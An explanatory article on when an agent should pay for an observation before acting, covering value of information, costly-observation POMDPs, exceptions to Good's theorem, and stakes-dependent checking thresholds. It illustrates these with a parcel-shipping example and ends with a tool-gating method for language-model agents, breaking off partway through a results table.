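# When an agent should pay to observe before acting

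## What does it mean to pay for an observation?

An agent that has to act without knowing all the relevant facts can often find some of them out first by using money or another resource. A doctor can order a blood test before changing a treatment, and a phone can switch on its location sensor before suggesting a restaurant. The test costs money and the sensor drains the battery. The theory of costly observation deals with when an observation is worth the resources it uses. It belongs partly to decision theory and partly to reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error.

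An agent that ships parcels for a shop might receive an order from a customer whose address the shop last confirmed eleven months ago. The agent can ship to that address now, write to the customer and ship after getting an answer, or decline the order, which loses only the sale. Shipping now is the best option if the customer still lives there and probably the worst if not, since the shop then has to send a second parcel. Writing first takes a day and a little of the customer's patience, whatever the answer is.

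### State, belief and policy

The state is the set of facts about the world that determine what happens next and what an action earns. Here only one fact matters, whether the address is still right, so there are two possible states, "current" and "moved". The agent does not see which state holds. Instead it has a belief, which is a probability for each state given everything the agent has done and seen.

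Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of customers move in any month and that nobody moves back. On the day the shop confirmed the address, the agent's probability that the address was current was 1. As that information aged, the probability fell to 0.98 after one month and to 0.98¹¹, or about 0.80, after eleven months.

Now suppose the agent runs the name through a postal database. The database flags 70 percent of the people who have moved and also, through clerical errors, 10 percent of those who have not. The flag comes up. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of seeing the flag in that state, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

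P(moved | flag) = (0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64

If no flag had come up, the same calculation would have given 0.06 / 0.78, or about 0.08. So the lookup moves the agent's belief from 0.20 to either 0.64 or 0.08. Weighted by how often each result occurs (22 and 78 percent of the time), the two must average to 0.20, so the agent can't expect the lookup to raise or lower its belief on average. The lookup helps only if the agent would act differently at 0.64 than at 0.08.

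A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief, or to every history of actions and observations. An example is "Ship if the probability of a move is below 0.1, otherwise write to the customer", which may be a good or bad policy depending on the costs.

The standard model of an agent that acts in steps and always sees the state is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for moving from state s to state s′ under action a, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Monahan (1982) recalls an older picture of an MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads, then adds fog, so that the frog is unsure which pad it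 is on but can get information about that before it jumps.

The foggy version is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds a set of possible observations and a function O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. After each action and observation the agent turns its old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

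The sum carries the old belief forward in time, as in the eleven months when the address went stale. The factor in front of the sum corrects the result for what the agent has just observed, as the flag did, and ∝ stands for the rescaling. This is workable because, as Monahan explains, the belief summarises everything in the history that matters for the decision, so one can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs.

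An optimal policy for an MDP with finitely many states can be written as a table with one row per state. A policy over beliefs is harder to write down because it has to cover a continuum, even in the parcel case, where the belief is a single number between 0 and 1.

### Putting a price on the look

In an ordinary POMDP, the agent receives observations without requesting or paying for them. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) gives the current standard form: the agent takes an action, receives an observation that gives incomplete information about the state, and goes on to the next action. White (1991), in *A Survey of Solution Techniques for the Partially Observed Markov Decision Process*, counts costly observations among the things POMDPs can represent. One way to represent them is to add actions that only produce an informative observation and a negative reward.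 But observing is then one action among many, and a general-purpose algorithm cannot distinguish it from the others.

The action-contingent noiselessly observable MDP, or ACNO-MDP, makes that decision explicit. The cleanest definition comes from Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*. An ACNO-MDP is a tuple

(S, A × M, P, R, C, Ω, O, γ)

in which S, A, P, R and γ are the parts of an ordinary MDP. What is new is that every choice is now a pair ⟨a, m⟩. The control action a comes from A and affects the world. The measurement m comes from M = {0, 1} and affects only what the agent sees. Measuring has a cost C(1) = c, which is zero or more, and not measuring is free, so C(0) = 0. The set of observations Ω contains every state plus one blank, written ⊥. The observation function O leaves nothing to chance: with m = 1 the agent receives the exact new state, and with m = 0 it receives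 the blank, which tells it nothing.

A single step then goes as follows. The world is in state s_t, which the agent may or may not know. The agent picks ⟨a_t, m_t⟩ on the strength of its belief. The world moves to s_{t+1} with the probabilities in P, and the agent gets a reward, a bill for the measurement if it made one, and either s_{t+1} or the blank. It looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t) − C(m_t) ) ]

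which is the expected discounted reward minus the observation costs. The subtraction makes sense only if both are in the same units. In practice that is often the hardest part to defend, since somebody has to decide how many units of reward a blood sample or an annoyed customer is worth.

When c is zero, the agent may as well look every time, and the problem is an ordinary MDP again. When c is large enough, the agent never looks and chooses each action from its current belief. The interesting cases are the values of c in between, where the agent has to decide when to look.

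All-or-nothing observations also make the agent's beliefs much simpler. After a look, the agent is certain of the state. After a blank, it applies only the forward step of the update, because it has no new information to correct the prediction. Its belief therefore depends only on the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since. Reisinger and Tam (2023), in *Markov decision processes with observation costs*, simplify this further by assuming that the agent cannot change its action without looking first, as when a patient stays on the same drug until the next scan. The belief then depends only on the last state seen, the action in force, and the time since the look. If the agent can vary its actions between looks, the belief depends on the whole sequence of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows without limit as the gap gets longer.

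### Where the models differ

Papers on costly observation share this outline but fill in three details differently, and results from one version do not automatically hold in another.

Definitions differ on whether the agent looks before or after it acts. In Krale and colleagues' definition, the agent chooses an action and a measurement together, and the measurement shows the state after the action, so it helps with the next action but not the current one. Reisinger and Tam put the look first, as do Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*. Monahan remarks that the order makes no real difference in an ordinary POMDP, apart from the update formula. That is nearly right for paid looks, since a look at the end of Monday shows the same state as a look at the start of Tuesday if nothing happens overnight. But an agent that can look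 only after acting has to base its first action on its initial belief. The parcel agent, for example, would have to use a step on "wait, and measure" before it could ship to a confirmed address. The order also matters if free information arrives overnight, because an agent that decides on Tuesday can use that information when choosing whether to look.

Observations also differ in whether they are exact. Repeating an exact observation immediately is pointless. If the observation is noisy, like the postal database, a second one may well be worth paying for, and the agent has to decide how many to make and of which kind. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, give the example of a doctor examining a suspicious skin blemish, who can look at it and touch it immediately or order a laboratory analysis that costs more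 and takes longer. Their framework allows several classes of measurement, each with its own cost, although the algorithm they test has only one. A later survey by Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describes a design in which the agent chooses how accurate a measurement will be and pays less for a less accurate one. Gao and colleagues combine noisy and exact observations in a design where the agent receives noisy signals free at every step and can pay to see the hidden part of the state exactly.

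Models differ in whether the agent sees its reward when it does not observe, a detail that is easy to overlook. Suppose the customer has a monthly subscription and pays on delivery. The agent then learns from each payment, without asking anyone, that the parcel arrived and so the address was right that month. A visible reward gives the agent free information about the state whenever different states give different rewards. In Krale and colleagues' model, the agent sees its reward at every step, measured or not, but their belief update for an unmeasured step uses only the transition probabilities and so ignores this information. Reisinger and Tam instead assume that the agent earns its reward at every step but sees it only if it has paid to observe.

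Bellinger and colleagues (2023) say it is unclear in the literature whether an agent that skips a measurement still sees its reward, and most authors assume it does. They think the agent cannot know the reward without measuring, so in their experiments it receives a fixed bonus instead when it skips a measurement. On a pole-balancing task, the bonus was 1.1, while the reward for a measured step was 1. This approach is defensible, but it changes what the agent is maximising, so the scores are not comparable with those that count the full reward and subtract a cost.

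Gao and colleagues distinguish between hidden rewards and hidden states, which matters for any agent that runs for a long time. If only the reward is hidden, the agent can learn what its actions earn on average and eventually has no reason to keep measuring. It may never reach that point if the state is hidden. The shop can know the 2 percent monthly rate exactly and still not know whether a particular customer has moved.

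### Where the idea comes from

The idea of paying for an observation is older than reinforcement learning. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) analysed decisions in which the agent can buy information by experiment, and defined an experiment's net gain as the value of its information minus its cost. They suggested that both could be measured in patients cured or hours of research instead of money. In *Information Value Theory* (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard asked what one should pay a perfect clairvoyant, and took the answer as an upper bound on the worth of any real experiment on the same question. Operations researchers met the problem in machine maintenance and quality control, where inspections cost money and wear can go unnoticed without them. Reisinger and Tam found this work scattered over several fields under names such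 as "optimal inspections" and "costly observations". In 2020 Bellinger and colleagues brought it into reinforcement learning as "active measure" learning, with an agent that maximises what they call the costed return. A year later, in *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs*, Nam, Fleming and Brunskill named the ACNO-MDP and proved how much experience is enough to learn a good policy in one. They acknowledged earlier work on the same set-up by Zubek and Dietterich, and then by Bellinger's group. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) generalises the model by letting each action reveal the state with some probability, which in an ACNO-MDP can only be 0 or 1.

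The same choice now comes up for language-model agents, programs in which a language model reads a task as text, picks a step such as running a command or sending a message, and reads the result before picking the next one. These agents check things by searching, running tests and asking people questions, and each check takes time, computing or somebody's attention.

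## How much is one observation worth?

An observation is worth what it adds, on average, to the decision that follows it. Let U(a, s) be the utility of taking action a in state s, meaning how good the result is for the agent, and let o stand for what the agent might observe. The value of information, or VOI, is

VOI = E_o[ max_a E[U(a, s) | o] ] − max_a E[U(a, s)]

The part after the minus sign is the expected utility of the best action the agent can choose now. The part before it is the expected utility of choosing after observing. To calculate this, the agent updates its belief for each possible observation, finds the best action under that belief, and weights that action's expected utility by the probability of the observation. The agent should observe if the difference between the two parts is greater than the observation cost.

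### The parcel example

The parcel agent gives a probability of 0.2 to the customer having moved. Suppose that shipping to a wrong address costs 4, declining the order costs 1, and shipping to the right address costs nothing. Suppose also that a check shows only whether the old address is still right, so an agent that learns of a move can do no better than decline. Acting blind, the agent compares two expected losses:

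ship: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8

decline: 1

The agent ships, with an expected loss of 0.8. If the probability of a move is p, the expected loss from shipping is 4p, so the agent ships when p is below 0.25 and declines when p is above 0.25.

With perfect information, the agent knows whether the address is current. With probability 0.8 it is, and the agent ships and loses nothing. With probability 0.2 the customer has moved, and the agent declines and loses 1. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, compared with 0.8 without the check, so the check is worth up to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Howard's clairvoyant could charge no more than this. If writing to the customer would lose the shop 0.7 in delay and goodwill, the agent can therefore rule it out without estimating how reliable the answer would be.

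Imperfect information takes one more step, because the agent has to work out what to believe after each result. Take a check that is right 90 percent of the time, whichever state holds. The result "moved" comes up with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the agent's belief in a move then rises to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. Shipping would now cost 2.77 on average, so the agent declines and loses 1. The result "current" comes up with probability 0.74, and the belief falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.027. The agent ships, at an expected loss of about 0.11. Together:

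0.26 × 1 + 0.74 × 0.108 = 0.26 + 0.08 = 0.34

The check is therefore worth up to 0.8 − 0.34 = 0.46, which is 0.14 less than a perfect one. Of that difference, 0.08 comes from good orders the agent declines after a false alarm, and 0.06 from moves the check misses. The postal database from the previous section is worth 0.34 by the same arithmetic.

Treating these numbers as prices assumes that paying 0.46 lowers the agent's utility by 0.46. If utility is not linear in money, the agent has to solve for the price at which looking and not looking have the same expected utility.

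### Why free information cannot lower expected utility

The expected utility of any single action is a linear function of the belief. In the parcel case, a graph with p on the horizontal axis shows shipping as the sloping line −4p and declining as the flat line −1. The agent always takes the better action, so the value of acting at belief p, written V(p), is the higher of the two lines. It falls from 0 to −1 as p rises from 0 to 0.25 and stays at −1 after that.

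The maximum of several linear functions is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) derives the sign of the value of information from this fact. Conversely, *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that every convex function of the belief is the value function of some decision problem.

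An observation replaces the belief b with one of several new beliefs b_o, which must average to b. Jensen's inequality states that for a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average. So

E_o[ V(b_o) ] ≥ V( E_o[b_o] ) = V(b)

The VOI is the left side minus the right side, so it cannot be negative. In the parcel case, the 90 percent check moves the belief to either 0.027 or 0.69. The straight line joining those two points on the graph of V has height −0.34 at p = 0.2, where V itself is −0.8. The vertical gap is the 0.46 from before.

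An observation is worth nothing if the same action is best whatever the agent sees, because the agent's expected utility is the same as if it had acted at once. This is true even if the observation changes the agent's belief. For example, a check that is right 55 percent of the time moves the parcel agent's belief from 0.20 to either 0.23 or 0.17. Both are below 0.25, so the agent ships either way and the check is worth nothing. In this example, a check has to be right more than about 57 percent of the time to be worth anything.

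I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967 in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that the expected utility of acting on more evidence is at least as high, and is higher unless the same act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. He applied this to evidence a person already holds by treating looking at their own records as another free observation.

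Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that several people reached the idea before Good. Ramsey proved a version before his death in 1930, but his note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), stayed in an archive until Brian Skyrms found it in 1986. Hosiasson published related arguments about repeated bets in 1931, and L. J. Savage gave an independent proof in 1954. The argument extends to decisions within a longer task. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) replaces U with the long-run value of each action and proves that basing a choice on a larger set of observations never lowers an agent's expected value.

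### Where the proof fails

According to Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, Good assumed that the observation is free and does not change the available actions or their utilities. He also assumed that the agent's actions have no bearing on which state holds, that the agent maximises expected utility, and that it is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds a technical condition on the agent's probabilities that matters only when there are infinitely many states.

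Observing can change what the actions are worth. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz adapts an example about a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader could look up the villain for free before choosing, but that would spoil the novel. A later section covers physical measurements, which can also disturb what they measure.

Other people may react to what the agent knows. Suppose a carrier covers misdelivered parcels for a fee of 0.1, but only for shops that have not checked the address, because a shop that had checked would buy cover only for parcels with bad addresses. A shop that does not check pays 0.1 and ships. A shop that checks loses the cover and has an expected loss of 0.2, even if the check is perfect and free.

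Schwarz describes a stranger case. A psychologist has predicted which of two boxes the agent would pick if it knew nothing, and has put a dollar in that box. A bystander offers a note naming the box with the dollar, and the agent thinks the note is 90 percent likely to be right. Without the note, the agent can expect to win the dollar. If it reads the note and follows it, it wins only 90 percent of the time. Good's formula gives the wrong answer because it values each box at 50 cents before the agent reads the note, although whichever box the agent picks without the note probably holds the dollar.

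An agent may also mishandle what it sees. Neth argues that even a rational agent should give some probability to updating badly, and that expected utility theory can then require it to refuse free information. In the parcel example, suppose the agent might read the result of a check backwards, declining on "current" and shipping on "moved". Misreading the 90 percent check this way would raise the expected loss from 0.34 to 1.46, so the agent should refuse the check only if it thinks a mix-up is more than 41 percent likely. For a weaker check that is right 60 percent of the time, a 14 percent chance of a mix-up is enough to justify refusing.

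Even correct use of Bayes' rule can mislead an agent that does not know exactly what it has observed. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* describes an unmarked clock whose single hand points to 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. A glance narrows the possibilities to the true position and its two neighbours. The agent may bet on "even" or "odd", winning 0.40 if it is right and losing 0.60 if it is wrong. If the hand is at 1, the glance leaves 4, 1 and 2, two of which are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. The same happens at every position, so an agent that looks always loses 0.60, while one that does not look refuses both bets and loses nothing. Good's proof applies only when observations sort the states into separate groups, and here the groups overlap. An agent that knew exactly which three positions the glance had left could work out that the hand was on the middle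 one.

### An agent that refuses free information

The most debated exception concerns agents that do not maximise expected utility. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows an agent to care more about bad outcomes than their probabilities alone would justify. With the possible utilities ordered from the worst, u₁, to the best, the theory values an option at

REU = u₁ + Σ_{i≥2} r( P(at least u_i) ) × (u_i − u_{i−1})

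If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², the chance of doing better than the worst case counts for less, so the agent is cautious. Ye gives this choice to such an agent:

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery B | −1 | 4 | 0 |

If the agent chooses now, it values A at (1/2)² + (1/6)² ≈ 0.28 and B at −1 + (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.14, so it prefers A. It can also find out first, for free, whether state 3 holds. If state 3 holds, both lotteries pay 0. If not, A is worth 1 + (1/3)² ≈ 1.11 and B is worth −1 + 5 × (2/3)² ≈ 1.22, so the agent switches to B. Finding out therefore leads to the same payoffs as choosing B now. Because the agent currently values A more than B, it prefers not to know. An agent that maximises expected utility would choose B with or without the information.

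*Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (Buchak, 2010) explains such refusals by the risk that evidence will mislead the agent. In state 1, learning that state 3 does not hold leads the agent to take B and lose 1, when it would otherwise have taken A and gained 2. An expected-utility maximiser faces this risk too, but for that agent the chance of choosing a better action always makes up for it.

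The theory appeals because it permits choices that many people find reasonable, such as the Allais preferences. Campbell-Moore and Salow describe these in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019) using 100 lottery tickets. Many people prefer a sure $1,000 to a gamble in which ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 11 pay $2,000 and the rest pay $1,000. But if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people prefer the gamble. Someone who learns that their ticket is among the first 11 faces the same choice in both versions, so in one version they must switch from the option they originally preferred, and there they would rather not find out. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that any theory that permits these preferences, and assumes that people choose by their current preferences at each step, permits refusing free evidence.

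Some critics take this as a reason to reject the theory. In a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed objects that the agent refuses the information even though it expects to be glad of it, or at least indifferent, whatever it turns out to be. Rachael Briggs adds a small bonus for accepting the information. The agent turns down both, although it would have been better off in every state if it had taken the bonus and kept its original choice.

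In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that this depends on what counts as an option. If the agent controls only its present choice, sticking to its original plan isn't an option, because it knows it will switch later. If it can bind itself, it can take the information and the bonus and still keep to the plan. Ye generalises this second case. If an agent is sure to follow whichever plan looked best beforehand, more informative evidence never leaves it worse off by its original standards, whether or not it maximises expected utility.

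Agents with imprecise beliefs, who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, raise the same difficulty. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, treat it as a conflict between the attractive views that such beliefs can be rational and that it is never rational to pay to avoid free evidence. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers an agent that ranks policies by their lowest expected value over the range. Free information can have negative value for this agent if the agent must act on the result, but not if it may commit to a policy that ignores the result.

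The exception holds for an agent that decides once and can't commit itself, but it matters less for an agent that ships thousands of parcels. Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk aversion and the long run* that Buchak's theory gives nearly the same recommendations as expected utility theory if agents judge whole courses of action instead of single choices, as many theorists assume they should.

### Information gain and Blackwell's theorem

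It is tempting to choose the check that reduces uncertainty most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

in bits. The expected information gain of a check is the entropy of the current belief minus the average entropy after the check. The formula contains no actions and no utilities, so it can't measure what the check is worth to a particular decision.

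Expected information gain and the value of an observation can rank the same checks in opposite orders. Suppose a registry confirms one in five of the addresses that are still current and never confirms an outdated one. For the parcel agent, the registry's expected information gain is about 0.057 bits, compared with about 0.019 bits for a check that is right 60 percent of the time. But if the registry doesn't confirm the address, the probability of a move rises only to 0.238, which is still below the 0.25 threshold for declining. The agent ships either way, so the registry is worth nothing. The 60 percent check can raise the probability to 0.27, where declining is better, so it is worth 0.04.

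David Blackwell proved in 1951 that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when adding random noise to its results can reproduce the other's. The noise must not depend on the state. Statisticians call the noisier source a garbling of the other. In Ye's example, one weather forecast is right 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent. Someone with the better forecast can follow it with probability 7/8 and reverse it otherwise, and will then be right with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. They can therefore carry out any plan that works with the worse forecast. It is harder to prove the converse, that if neither source is a garbling of the other, each is strictly better for some decision.

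Most pairs of sources have no such ranking. Neither the registry nor the 60 percent check is a garbling of the other, so the better choice depends on the decision. If a lost parcel cost 100 instead of 4, the registry would be worth 0.16 and the 60 percent check would be worth nothing, because only confirmation with certainty would then justify shipping. Ye points out that expected entropy reduction gives no ranking that holds for every decision. But it does give a number for every pair of sources, so it is convenient when nobody has yet decided what the information is for.

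### Checks that are worth more together

The calculations so far value a check as if the agent had to act right after it. An agent that uses this value to decide whether to keep checking is following the one-step rule, and it can stop too soon.

Suppose two fair coins are hidden under cups, and the agent can bet on whether they match, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Betting without looking has an expected value of 0. Looking at only one coin is worth nothing, because the other is still equally likely to be heads or tails. Looking at both guarantees a win, so the two looks together are worth 1. At a price of 0.1 per look, buying both has a net value of 0.8, but under the one-step rule the first look has a net value of −0.1, so the agent never takes it.

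The values of separate checks do not simply add up. What does hold is

VOI(both) = VOI(first) + E[ VOI(second, given the first result) ]

which for the coins is 0 + 1. The one-step rule leaves out the last term. That term is never negative, so the rule can only undervalue the start of a series of checks. If the rule gives a look a positive net value, looking really is better than acting at once, because the agent can still act straight afterwards.

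The same thing happens with ordinary weak evidence. One check that is right 55 percent of the time was worth nothing to the parcel agent. Two such checks with independent errors are worth about 0.02 together, because if both results are "moved", the agent's belief rises to 0.27 and it declines. It needs the second check only if the first result is "moved", so it runs 1.47 checks on average.

Valuing checks jointly takes more computation, because m yes-or-no checks have 2^m possible combinations of results. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) offers a shortcut for choices that depend on a single yes-or-no hypothesis. It gives each result a weight of evidence, the logarithm of how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the results are independent given whether the hypothesis is true, their weights add up. For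 large m, the total is then roughly normally distributed by the central limit theorem, and the agent needs only the probability that it crosses the threshold for changing the action.

The shortcut works for many weak address checks with independent errors. It fails for the coins, because heads on one coin is equally likely whether or not the two match. Each coin therefore has a weight of zero and the weights sum to zero, even though seeing both coins settles the bet.

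## Do higher stakes always call for more checking?

Raising the loss from a mistake can make a check worthwhile, but raising it further can make the same check no longer worthwhile. In the parcel example so far, shipping to a wrong address cost 4. Here that loss varies and the other values stay fixed: the probability of a move is 0.2, declining the order costs 1, and a check costs 0.1 and is right 90 percent of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, study agents that act on facts they stored in earlier sessions. They prove that as the loss rises, the best choice can move from acting blind to checking, and then to declining without a check.

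### Where the limits come from

Let L be the loss from shipping to a wrong address. The agent compares three expected losses:

ship now: 0.2L

decline now: 1

check, then ship only if the answer is "current": 0.1 + 0.26 + 0.02L = 0.36 + 0.02L

In the last line, 0.1 is the price of the check. As before, the answer is "moved" in 26 percent of cases, and the check misses a move in 2 percent.

Shipping and checking have the same expected loss when 0.2L = 0.36 + 0.02L, which gives L = 2. Checking and declining have the same expected loss when 0.36 + 0.02L = 1, which gives L = 32. So the agent should ship without checking when L is below 2, check when it is between 2 and 32, and decline when it is above 32.

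| Loss from a wrong address | Ship now | Check first | Decline now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | ship |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 1 | check |
| 20 | 4 | 0.76 | 1 | check |
| 100 | 20 | 1.1 | 1 | decline |

In the first and last rows, the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer was, so the check only adds its price. At a loss of 1, the answer "moved" raises the expected loss from shipping to 0.69, which is still less than the cost of declining. At a loss of 100, the answer "current" leaves a 2.7 percent chance that the customer has moved. Shipping would then lose 2.7 on average, so the agent would still decline. Above a loss of 37, the check can't change the decision, because even the answer "current" leaves too much risk to ship. The upper limit for checking is lower, at 32, because above that the check saves less than it costs.

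The check's value, before subtracting its price, is zero for losses up to 1.44. It then rises to a peak of 0.64 at a loss of 5, where shipping blind and declining blind are equally good, and falls back to zero at a loss of 37. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows that this is the usual pattern. Measured in utility, information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options, and less the more strongly they already prefer one. At a loss of 100, the parcel agent prefers declining so strongly that a check that is wrong one time in ten can't change its decision.

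The height of the peak also gives the price above which checking is never worthwhile. If p is the probability of an error, κ the cost of declining and r the reliability of the check, the formulas in Wang and colleagues' proof put the peak at

κ(1 − p)(2r − 1)

which here is 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the check cost more than that, the agent would ship below a loss of 5, decline above it, and never check.

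### Better checks and second checks

With a perfect check, the agent ships only to current addresses, so the loss L does not affect the cost of checking, which is 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3. That beats shipping blind once L is above 1.5, and it always beats declining, so checking remains the best choice however large L gets. The exception is a perfect check that costs (1 − p)κ or more, here 0.8. At high stakes, the agent would otherwise decline every order, so the check can save only the 80 percent of sales that would have gone well. If it costs at least that much, the agent does no better by checking than by choosing to ship or decline without a check.

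The upper limit is very sensitive to the check's error rate. If the check is right 99 percent of the time instead of 90, the lower limit falls only from 2 to about 1.5, but the upper limit rises from 32 to about 347. For valuable parcels, making the check more reliable therefore matters much more than making it cheaper.

Wang and colleagues' result is for an agent that can make one check. Suppose the parcel agent can buy a second one at the same price, with independent errors. At a loss of 100, it can check once, check again if the first answer is "current", and ship only if both answers agree. Both are "current" with probability 0.65, and in 0.002 of all cases the customer has moved anyway. The expected loss is

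0.1 + 0.74 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.002 × 100 ≈ 0.72

which is better than declining, although neither check would be worth buying alone. This is the failure of the one-step rule again, and high stakes make it more likely, because one confirmation is then rarely enough. So "decline without a check" really means that no affordable combination of checks could make the action safe enough.

### Why a reliability score cannot decide

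Doctors have used similar limits for decades, but usually on the probability of disease rather than the stakes. Pauker and Kassirer introduced them in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor withholds treatment if the probability is below a lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above a higher one, and tests only if it is between the two.

The stakes move both thresholds. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023), a review, gives figures for hospital patients with HIV who may have tuberculosis outside the brain, based on clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases. For a stable patient, a rapid genetic test is useful when the probability of tuberculosis is between 8.2 and 97 percent. For an unstable patient, the range is 0.08 to 23 percent. At a probability of 40 percent, the doctor should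 test the stable patient but treat the unstable one, who has more at stake, immediately and without testing. Even a negative result would leave the unstable patient with too high a probability of tuberculosis to go untreated.

The same shift happens in the parcel case. At a loss of 4, the 90 percent check is worth its price if the probability of a move is between about 7 and 67 percent. If 2 percent of customers move each month, the agent should ship without checking for three months after it last confirmed an address, and start checking in the fourth. At a loss of 100, the range is 0.2 to 7.4 percent, so the agent should check an address that is one to three months old and decline from the fourth month on. A rule such as "check any address older than three months" works for the cheap parcel. For the expensive one, it skips the useful checks in the first three months and pays for later checks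 that can't help.

Wang and colleagues conclude more generally that a score based only on the stored fact, such as its age, its source or the agent's confidence in it, is not enough to decide whether to check. Both parcels get the same score, so no cut-off can produce both decisions. The score is still useful as an estimate of p, but the agent also needs to know what it would lose by being wrong or by declining, and how good its checks are.

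EnvProbe, which Song and Cai (2026) describe in *Ask the World Before Acting*, scores each stored belief by adding four numbers: its importance to the task, its relevance to the next action, the time since the agent last verified it, and the agent's uncertainty about it. The agent checks the belief with the highest score if that score passes a fixed threshold. The score depends on the next action but not on how serious an error would be, so a belief about an address gets the same score whether the parcel going there is cheap or expensive. Song and Cai designed EnvProbe to keep an agent's picture of the world accurate, not to decide whether a particular action is safe.

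Telling a language model how high the stakes are does not reliably make it cautious enough. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer questions or abstain, and raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. The models' choices hardly changed. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found much the same in small open models. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent, but raising the confidence required to answer from 50 to 90 percent had almost no effect. Moon also cites a case study in which four frontier models did abstain more as the required confidence rose, but at the higher levels they still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

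### How AMV-Guard works

Wang and colleagues try to apply the theory outside the language model with AMV-Guard, a gate between an agent and its tools (AMV stands for action-conditioned memory verification). When the agent proposes an action that would change something, the gate uses a language model and a set of rules about each tool to list the facts the action relies on. A statistical model then estimates how likely each stored fact is to be wrong, based on features such as its age, its source and any entries that conflict with it.

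The gate uses these probabilities to calculate the expected loss from going ahead. It allows the action only if that loss is no greater than the loss from declining and is below a fixed limit. The probability of a loss above the limit must also be at most 5 percent. These last two conditions make the gate stricter than the parcel calculation, which only compares averages.

Before it allows or declines the action, the gate calculates the net value of each available check and runs the best one if its value is positive. If no single check has positive value, the gate looks for a pair worth running together. It updates its estimates after each result and repeats the process. If a result shows that a required fact is almost certainly false, the gate returns the action to the agent, which can propose another or find that nothing is left to do.

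On the cases Wang and colleagues used for tuning, adding the search for pairs raised the share of safe actions the gate approved from 17 percent to 100 percent. It also raised the average cost of checks from 0.06 to 1.21.

They also warn against scoring a check by how much it reduces the risk of the planned action. A check has value only if it can change the action, so a system that scored checks this way would never run one.

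### Results on ToolSandbox

Wang and colleagues tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated phone that Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) built to test how well language models use tools. Its contacts, messages and settings depend on each other. For example, the agent can't send a message while mobile service is off, and can't turn the service on in low-battery mode.

In each test case, the agent first built up a memory in one session. The researchers then either changed the phone's state without telling the agent or left it unchanged for comparison, and recorded the first state-changing action the agent proposed from memory. Some changes affected facts that the action relied on and others did not. Some of the checks were unreliable, unavailable or in conflict with each other. The researchers ran each of the 640 test cases with three random seeds for the check results.

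AMV-Guard was compared with an agent that always proceeds, one that always verifies, an adapted version of EnvProbe, and a static version of the gate. The static version uses the same probabilities, costs and reliabilities, but it chooses its checks in advance and does not reconsider them after each answer.

| Policy | Average cost of checks | Harmful actions the gate passed | Cases with an approved action | Raw harm |
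|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 0 | 66.67% | 100% | 68.75% |
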